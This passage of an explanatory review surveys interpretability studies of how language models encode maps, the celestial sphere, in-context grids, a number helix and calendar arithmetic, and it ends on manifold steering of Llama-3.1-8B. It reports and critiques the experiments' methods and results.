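where $z$ is a location, each $f_k$ is a pattern over the map and $u_k$ is the direction that encodes it. In layer 16 of the smallest Llama 2 model, the best pattern for American places was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. When Modell rotated the top 32 patterns to make each as localised as possible, many of them picked out single states.

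A linear probe couldn't single out Kansas on a flat sheet, just as it can't single out a value in the middle of a straight line. So either the surface in Llama 2 bends through many dimensions, as the character-count curve does, or the model has a direction for each state, which is the membership objection again. Both could be true. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, and the tree that Bhalla and colleagues saw in their PCA plot of coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B would fit that guess.

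### The night sky

The sky as seen from Earth is a better test, because it closes up on itself in every direction and a flat chart has to cut it somewhere. In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for it in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. Their best-known plot shows 38 of these at layer 66 of Mistral Large 2, where each object forms its own small cloud on a sphere. The procedure was as follows:

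1. Insert each name into 25 templates, such as "on star maps X lies beside" and "the closest constellation to X is". None of them mentions coordinates.
2. Record the activation on the last token at every layer and apply PCA to all 4,700 activations.
3. Fit a linear map from the top four or eight components to the objects' true positions, written as points on a sphere of radius one.
4. Leave one object out, fit the map on the rest, and measure the angle between the predicted and true positions of the missing object. Repeat for every object.

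In the best layers of six of the models, the predictions had an $R^2$ of roughly 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Overfitting isn't a serious worry because the map from eight components has only 27 adjustable numbers to fit 564 coordinates. At layer 66 of Mistral Large 2, the sphere takes up three of the top four dimensions, and the fourth separates stars from constellations.

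Berdnikov and Liokumovich then tested two alternatives to a sphere. Star catalogues list positions by right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude, so the models might have learned a flat chart with those two axes. Such a chart would put neighbouring stars at opposite edges if one had a right ascension just above 0 degrees and the other just below 360. The researchers modelled the squared distance between each pair of objects' mean activations as a weighted sum of squared differences in the chart's and the sphere's coordinates. In the top eight components, right ascension got a weight of zero or less while the sphere's coordinates kept large positive weights, which rules out the flat chart in those components. The second alternative was a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth, but that distance had no consistent relationship with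 the star's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere.

How clearly the sphere appears depends strongly on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied templates and kept the kind that worked best, which asked about close neighbours and made clear that the subject was the night sky. With general prompts such as "X is composed mainly of", the sphere disappeared from the top eight principal components and was faint in the top 32.

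Like the colour prompts for Llama, the successful prompts end just before the model has to name an answer, so the activation may mostly encode the likely next words. Stars with the same neighbours have similar answers, and that alone could arrange them on a sphere, even if the model has no map from which it works out the answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't intervene on the sphere, so its role is unknown. There is some evidence that models don't need the sphere to locate stars. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the one model where the sphere hardly appeared, still gave the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly.

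### Deriving the sphere from symmetry

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether word statistics, which explain the circle of months, could also explain the sphere. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues answered with a theory that generalizes from the translation symmetry of months and years to other symmetries.

The theory starts from a group, which is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as shifting every month forward by some number of places. Word statistics are symmetric under the group if applying the same move $g$ to two words never changes their normalised co-occurrence score:

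$$M_{g\cdot x,\ g\cdot y} = M_{x,y}$$

When this holds, the principal components of the word embeddings come in blocks. The group determines which patterns each block can contain, while the text determines only how large each block is. For shifts around a cycle, the blocks are the sine and cosine pairs that produce the circle and saddle shapes of the months.

Musical chords have a richer symmetry because the 24 major and minor triads can be both transposed and inverted, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones. Storan and colleagues counted which triads occur near one another in 371 Bach chorales, and the symmetry explained 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence scores. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles in one plane, one for major chords and one for minor chords. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared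 with 0.40 for shuffled chord names, and the order around the circles was the circle of fifths.

For the sky, the moves are rotations. The statistics are symmetric if the score for two objects depends only on the angle $\gamma$ between them, so that $M_{xy} = C(\cos\gamma)$. The patterns are then spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. There are $2\ell+1$ of them for each degree $\ell$, and all those of one degree have the same variance, proportional to

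$$c_\ell = \frac12\int_{-1}^{1} C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt$$

Here $P_\ell$ is a Legendre polynomial, with $P_1(t) = t$ and $P_2(t) = (3t^2-1)/2$. The three harmonics of degree 1 are simply the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, so plotting them gives a sphere. The five of degree 2 include $xy$ and $x^2-y^2$, which have the same value at opposite points of the sky. As an example, take $C(t) = e^t$ and spread the objects evenly:

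| Degree | Components | Variance in each | Variance in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 23.8% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.6% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7% | 4.6% |

PCA should therefore return three strong components that form a sphere, then five weaker ones, then seven weaker still. Storan and colleagues tested this on activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. At layer 72 of Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mainly of degree 1, the next four were of degree 2, and degree 3 followed. Degree 1 is spread over four components instead of three because the difference between stars and constellations is mixed in. The best three-dimensional part of the first four components matched the true sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. In five of the seven models, the components were grouped by degree in roughly this order.

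Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation "is not a sphere", which is right if a sphere means the round surface of a ball in three dimensions. But the representation still has the topology of a sphere and an intrinsic dimension of two, because adding harmonics of higher degree only ripples the surface into more dimensions and can't tear it.

The evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had practically no relationship to position in the sky, partly because names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 old astronomy books for those in which objects close together in the sky had higher co-occurrence scores. They found four, all at least partly stargazing guides. Embeddings computed from these four books placed 39 objects on a rough sphere, with a cosine similarity of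 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. But the researchers had chosen the books because their co-occurrence scores correlated with positions in the sky, so some resemblance was likely. The result shows that stargazing guides contain enough information to produce the sphere, but not that Mistral Large 2 learned it from them. The theorems, like the theory for months, cover word embeddings and not a transformer's activations.

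### A grid from a random walk

In all these cases, the concept's layout was in the training data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) invented a layout for each prompt, so it could not have come from the training data. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list, which looked like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". They did not mention a grid in the prompt. The model had to continue the list, and any neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

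At each context length, the researchers averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and applied PCA to the 16 means. With little context, the plot showed no grid. After many hundreds of words, the first two components at layer 26 showed the words in their grid positions. The same happened with a ring, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours, and with a hexagonal lattice. The training text could not have contained these arrangements, so a model can build a concept manifold from a single prompt.

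The arrangement also depends on the layer. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, where the prompt had put them. The usual order of the weekdays was harder to displace. When Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new order on a ring, the first two components at layer 21 still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in components 3 and 4. The worked example of seven days also had a differently ordered ring in those components, with no new order to learn, so a ring there isn't enough to show that the model learned the new order. But Park and colleagues also found that neighbours on the new ring moved closer together in components 3 and 4 as the context grew, which a fixed weekday circle wouldn't explain.

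They measured this closeness with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the mean activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the context grew, and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise this energy without collapsing to a point or a line, their first two principal components are the slowest waves that fit on the graph. For the grid, the real components matched these waves with cosine similarities of about 0.95.

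The waves also explain why the plotted grid looks stretched in the middle and squeezed at the edges. The slowest wave across four columns has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so this wave alone makes the middle gap 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Park and colleagues instead attribute the distortion to the walk visiting central words more often.

### Whether the model uses the grid

To test whether the components affect predictions, Park and colleagues replaced only the top two or three components of the activation on the last word of the walk with their average values for another word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

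| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top two components | 61% | 57% |
| Top three components | 77% | 68% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

The components clearly matter. But moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may make later layers treat the current word as "sand", and the model could then recall what followed "sand" earlier in the prompt without needing the grid.

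Arditi develops this alternative in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the token after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word last time, so that the model can predict it again. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is always a valid neighbour.

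When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 but the grid stayed in the PCA plot, so the model can have a clear grid and still do badly at the task. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random had little effect.

Previous-token heads could produce the grid by accident, because they mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid from PCA. The arithmetic is easiest on a ring, where the mixing is

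$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

This mixing multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $1+\cos\omega$, so it nearly doubles the slowest waves and removes the fastest. Random vectors contain all waves about equally, but after one round of mixing on a ring of ten words, the circle already holds about 60% of the variance. This account doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear even though the heads work from the start of the prompt.

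Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and a ring, using the same 16 words for both, and found both shapes in perpendicular sets of components. They expected simple copying to blend the two shapes into one. But if the two arrangements are unrelated, their slow waves are nearly perpendicular, so averaging over both kinds of neighbour could also leave both shapes visible. They also patched late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which raised the predictions for grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and an activation so near the output may just carry over that prompt's prediction. Their steering experiments are stronger evidence for their view that copying and a representation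 of the whole graph operate in parallel.

A model that had learned the grid as a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. The models usually named a valid neighbour when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and the answer came a few formatting tokens later, although the grid in their activations was just as clear. In a second task, examples after the walk paired each word with the word two steps below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models completed new pairs correctly about 40% of the time. Some got over 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but mostly failed to apply it to a grid they had worked out from the walk.

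## Numbers, and whether calendar arithmetic uses the circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) add two numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that the models place each number on a kind of helix and add by rotating it. The one model that researchers have tested closely on calendar arithmetic does not answer "What month is six months after August?" in the same way, by rotating August halfway round the month circle.

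### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, they found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the activations after the first layer. These periods make sense in base 10, since a wave of period 10 tracks the last digit and a wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. For numbers up to 99, the first principal component also increased almost linearly with the number.

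The same periods appear in many models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in both transformers and linear recurrent networks. It also proved that waves with these periods are necessary but not sufficient for a probe to recover a number's remainder, so two models with nearly identical waves can differ greatly in how well a probe works.

To combine the line with the waves, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for the number $a$ as

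$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. Each column of the matrix $C$ is a direction in activation space. A line and one circle would give an ordinary helix, and here four circles share one line.

They fitted $C$ to the activations on the first number of each sum. They reduced these activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, found the coefficients by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space. The model has not yet read the second number, so there are only 100 different activations, and reducing them to 100 dimensions made the regression smaller without losing information.

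The causal test replaced a real activation with the formula's output. For example, the researchers could run 52 + 26, replace the activation on "52" with the formula's value for 17, and measure how much the logit of 43 rises. They compared the helix with the whole activation for 17, with its first nine principal components, and with a polynomial that has as many terms as the helix. These are the average rises in GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

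| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix does better than PCA on addition and subtraction but worse on multiplication and division, so GPT-J's activations must contain information about numbers that the helix formula doesn't capture. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt GPT-J's addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

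Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to numbers in a shuffled order, and patching with the shuffled version had no useful effect. This control, which the weekday patching lacked, makes the evidence for the number helix considerably stronger. Their continuity test is less informative, because any smooth curve would pass it. They fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, then checked where those numbers landed, and 93 came out between 89 and 95.

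### Adding on several clocks

The proposed method of addition is the "Clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described in a small network trained on modular addition. In GPT-J it has four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
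4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Take 17 + 26. On the circle of period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $360a/T$ degrees, and adding numbers means adding angles:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 26 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | remainder 3 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° | last digit 3 |
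| 100 | 61.2° | 93.6° | 154.8° | 43 |

The other circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100. Suppose the model scores each candidate $c$ by adding up $\cos(2\pi(43-c)/T)$ over the four circles. The correct answer, 43, scores 4. On the period-100 circle alone, 42 would be almost indistinguishable from 43, but with all four circles it scores only 1.12. The next-highest score is 3.81, for 33 and 53, which match 43 on every circle except the one of period 100.

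GPT-J's mistakes fit this account well. It gets 80.5% of the sums right, and 74% of the wrong numbers it gives are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They attribute the errors to the last step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10.

A straight line would be a poor way to add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their points on the line. This got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Over this range, an $R^2$ of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is far too large for exact arithmetic.

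The evidence for the Clock algorithm is good but incomplete. At some layers, a nine-term helix for $a+b$ reproduces the final token's effect better than 27 principal components do. The inputs to the most important neurons also rise and fall with the expected periods. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. The fit was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspect that Llama works differently because its MLPs have a different design.

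*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit halfway round its circle often changed the number correctly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) says researchers disagree over whether language models run an algorithm like the Clock or get correct answers from a "bag of heuristics".

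### Testing the rotation on calendar questions

If Llama-3.1-8B answered calendar questions by rotating round the month circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues found that it is much harder. They asked about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The last two columns divide all these questions by whether the count runs past the end of the cycle, taking January and Monday as the start:

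| Task | Correct, offsets up to one cycle | Correct, no wrap | Correct, wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

This pattern suggests that December is an end point for the model, although the errors alone are weak evidence. The difficulty also depends heavily on how researchers ask. Engels and colleagues used an easier test that compared only the scores of month names. On that test, the closely related Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month questions, although 78 of them run past December.

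To find where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer in a specified way. If $h_o$ is the activation in the prompt to be changed and $h_c$ the activation in the other prompt, the swap is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The model itself stays fixed during training. For instance, a subspace for the starting month should turn "two months after April" into a question with the answer December when it receives the contents from "six months after October".

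Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the offset and the answer, all at the final token. At layer 18, they had between 8 and 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for which the swap worked there:

| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
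| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Plain addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

The offset reaches the final token at around layer 15, and the starting value reaches it by layer 18. Swapping the starting month works about 80 percentage points less often after layer 18's MLP, because the model has already combined that month with the offset. The timing is the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The researchers then used the circular probe that Engels and colleagues introduced to look for the circle at the final token. They found a circle of starting values at the month's or day's own token throughout the network, but they could not reliably recover a circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared.

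This absence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the probe uses only the top five principal components, and a circle with little variance could lie outside them. Engels and colleagues, for example, found Mistral's circle of answers only after removing other variation.

### Moving a sum into a month question

To test more directly what kind of quantity the model had computed, Feucht and colleagues ran the prompt "6+8=" and copied the contents of the answer subspaces at layer 18 into the model's run on an unrelated question about months. The model then answered "February", the 14th month counting from January. Across sums, this worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

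In the reverse swap, the researchers moved the contents from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, and the model output "14". Across the month questions, it produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month.

A circle of twelve months can't explain this result, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it, March. Month questions with those two sums produced different numbers after the swap, so at layer 18 the model still represents the sums differently and hasn't yet reduced 15 to 3.

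The swap also shows that Llama sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but moving its activation from that question into an addition prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30. For month questions that Llama answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of swaps.

The strange answers that are 100 too high are also consistent with numbers being represented on circles. Circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all place 14 and 114 at the same point, because each period divides 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit undetermined because calendar questions never need it.

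These swaps are better evidence than the search that located layer 18. A subspace trained to make swaps succeed may do so partly because of the training. But the researchers trained the addition and month subspaces separately, and never trained either to move sums between the tasks.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ for every period $T$ up to 150. The probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 well. At longer periods the signal stayed strong but became more diffuse, and they chose 50 and 100 because these periods suit a base-10 number system. When they applied the same probes to the layer 18 activations for months, weekdays and hours, they again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

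The model appears to calculate with circles for numbers rather than months. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 2 shows that the sum is even, the circle of period 5 shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the circle of period 10 shows that its last digit is 4. Longer periods help to distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The model converts 14 to February only later.

To test these circles, the researchers steered the model towards a different sum $n'$. They replaced the readings of each pair of probes with

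$$\alpha r_T \sin\left(\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right), \qquad \alpha r_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the radius in the original run. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the predicted answers did become more likely for all four tasks.

However, the results use $\alpha = 10$, which makes the circles ten times their natural size and may overwhelm other information about the answer. The results show that later layers can read a sum from these planes, but they are weak evidence that those layers normally rely on these planes alone. Even with the enlarged circles, steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the result, acknowledges in a footnote that the enlargement leaves the account incomplete.

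The evidence for base-10 addition is clearer for months and hours than for weekdays. Months have an obvious numbering, but people disagree about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday. The swaps worked when Feucht and colleagues assumed that Llama represents Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. These numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 fall at the same point on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Still, the researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the week.

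### The 28 shared neurons

Each of the thousands of neurons in the layer 18 MLP adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose vectors lie largely in the answer subspace for plain addition. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the original 28.

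They then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The rest of the network ran as usual. For calendar and clock questions, the table covers offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

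This provides much of the evidence missing from the steering experiment, because it doesn't enlarge anything. The model clearly relies on these few neurons for all four tasks, including weekdays. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the network must also contribute. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, and it probably missed some neurons with long periods, since keeping only the 28 neurons mainly hurt sums of two large numbers.

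The neurons fall into groups by period. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation, after passing one through a nonlinear function. About 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting value and the other mainly for the offset. In one neuron of period 5, for example, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The outputs of each group add up to a vector in the plane for that period, and the vector's angle gives the remainder when the starting value plus the offset is divided by the period.

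These products could plausibly be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, because the identity for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ also multiplies a function of one angle by a function of the other. But Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement that identity. Their result also suggests that the dispute over whether models use algorithms or heuristics is partly about terminology. A neuron that responds to multiples of five is a simple heuristic on its own, but several such neurons together can add on a circle.

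Two neurons handle odd and even sums. When the researchers set only these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours. We would expect this if the circle of period 2 helps to separate numbers that lie close together on the larger circles.

### What the month circle contributes

Engels and colleagues had shown that moving a weekday's point on its circle changes the answer. The findings of Feucht and colleagues don't contradict this, because the two groups intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token, before the model copied it to the final token. That changes the answer regardless of how the model then does the addition.

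The circle can therefore represent which month or day the prompt named, while the model computes the sum elsewhere, in base 10. Llama-3.1-8B seems close to the hypothetical model described earlier, which identifies the day, converts it to a number and adds.

A circle appears again near the output, after the model has computed the sum. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along that later circle, at layer 28, so their smooth results aren't evidence of how the model adds. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, and the later circle may play some part in that conversion.

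A shape that is clearly visible in PCA may therefore not be the one the computation uses. The month circle accounts for plenty of variance, but a calculation may depend on a few directions with little variance, or take place at another token. Gupta and colleagues cite the calendar result to distinguish the geometry that researchers observe from the computation they infer from it.

Researchers who choose the layer with the clearest plot can also miss the layers that most affect the model's output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how models separate numbers with different digit counts. Patching along the relevant direction changed the model's confidence by up to 0.62 at layers 5 and 8, but by at most 0.06 at layers 16 to 27, where the geometry was clearest.

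The calendar result covers only addition questions in one model of moderate size. Feucht and colleagues didn't test Mistral, so it may rotate its weekday circle. They also didn't ask Llama to count backwards from July or to work out how many months separate July from September. Small networks trained only on modular addition do calculate on circles that match their task, and attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the curve for character counts. One clear exception shows that researchers can't infer an algorithm from a shape, but it can't be used to estimate how often the inference would be wrong.

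## Steering a model along a fitted curve

A researcher might still be able to control Llama's answers using a curve like the month circle, even though the model doesn't add months by rotating around it. Suppose we want to shift Llama-3.1-8B's answer from Monday to Friday in small steps. The usual steering method moves the activation along a chord, the straight line between the two days. Wurgaft and colleagues compared this with manifold steering, which moves the activation along a curve through the days in between. They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs and tested whether it corresponds to the activation curve.

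### Fitting the two curves

The researchers used four kinds of addition question: 49 about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. They kept 64 principal components, averaged the activations for each correct answer to get a centroid, and fitted a cubic spline that passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months, the curve is a closed loop, and each centroid's angle in the first two components determines its position on the loop. For letters and ages, the curve has two ends, and the researchers supplied the order of the centroids.

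The second curve, the behaviour manifold, runs through the model's output probabilities. The researchers added up the probabilities of each day's spellings, such as "Monday" and "monday", and grouped all other tokens as "other", so each weekday output is a list of eight probabilities. They averaged the lists that shared a correct answer, took the square roots of the averages and fitted a spline to the results.

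The square roots let them treat distances between outputs as ordinary distances. Because the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1,

$$\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}\right)^2 = 1$$

so every output becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points is the Hellinger distance times $\sqrt 2$. On this scale, a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.04 counts as much as a rise from 0.49 to 0.64, because both add 0.1 to the square root. To keep the spline on the sphere, the researchers fitted it in a flat space that touches the sphere and then mapped it back. Squaring the coordinates of any point on the curve gives valid probabilities again.

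The weekday outputs also form a loop in calendar order. Goodfire's post about the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, explains that when the model answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

### Distances along the curves

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far apart points are along each curve. If the two sets of distances are proportional, the curves have the same geometry apart from scale. The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the behaviour curve:

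| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because seven unrelated points could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model stored each day on its own perpendicular axis and put nearly all its probability on the correct answer. If one curve joined the seven activations in calendar order and another joined the seven outputs, then by symmetry the steps between consecutive days would all have the same length on a given curve. Distance along either curve would be proportional to the number of days, so the two distances would correlate perfectly. The straight-line distances between the days would all be equal, so they would predict nothing. A correlation of 0.999 for letters or ages is therefore little evidence of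 shape, especially since the researchers supplied the order.

### Along the curve and along the chord

Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along each path, for up to 50 pairs of values per task. At each point, they changed the last token's activation in 16 randomly chosen questions and averaged the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Along the chord, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some chords, words outside the concept had more probability in total than any single day, month, letter or age.

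The method guarantees part of this contrast because the curve passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Steering along it should therefore produce those answers even if the days are unrelated points.

The jump along the chord is more informative, because a flat circle would not produce it. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's centroid. These are the scores halfway along the chord from Monday to Thursday:

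| Arrangement of the days | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle of radius 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Seven perpendicular axes of length 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

On a flat circle, the chord from Monday to Thursday still passes through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, only closer to the centre, so those days score highest in the middle. If each day has its own perpendicular axis, the top day switches directly from Monday to Thursday. A rippled circle can produce either result. If we add a wave that goes round twice, the chord starts to skip the middle days once that wave has about 11% of the variance of the wave that goes round once. The jumps therefore suggest that the weekday shape at layer 28 bends well out of its plane, but they don't show whether it is a rippled loop or seven separate points.

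### Measuring how natural the outputs are

To compare the paths with a number, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each steered output lies from the behaviour curve $\mathcal{M}_y$. If $p(t)$ is the output at step $t$, the score for a path is

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{50}\ \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y}\left(-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right)$$

The inner sum is the overlap between two sets of probabilities, and it equals 1 when the sets are identical. Its negative logarithm is the Bhattacharyya distance. The formula finds the distance to the closest point on the behaviour curve at each step, then adds up these distances. A low total means the model's outputs stayed close to those it produces without steering.

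| Task | Curve | Chord | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

On average, steering along the curve scores about 2.8 times better, but the absolute scores for weekdays are small. The chord's total of 0.93 over 50 steps corresponds to an average overlap of about 98% with the nearest natural output, compared with 99% for the curve. If the model split its answer evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output put all the probability on one of them, that step alone would add about 0.35. Three such steps would exceed the chord's total, so the model probably gives ordinary answers along most of the chord and unusual ones only in a short stretch where it switches between days. The difference is larger for ages, where the average overlap is about 76% along the chord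 and 90% along the curve.

The score also depends on what counts as natural. The behaviour curve runs through average outputs for questions with a single correct answer. An even split between Monday and Thursday lies far from the curve, but it might be a sensible response to a question with two possible answers.

Besides following different paths, the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. Chord steering replaced all of it, while curve steering replaced only the 64 PCA components and left the rest unchanged. This could explain some of the difference in scores.

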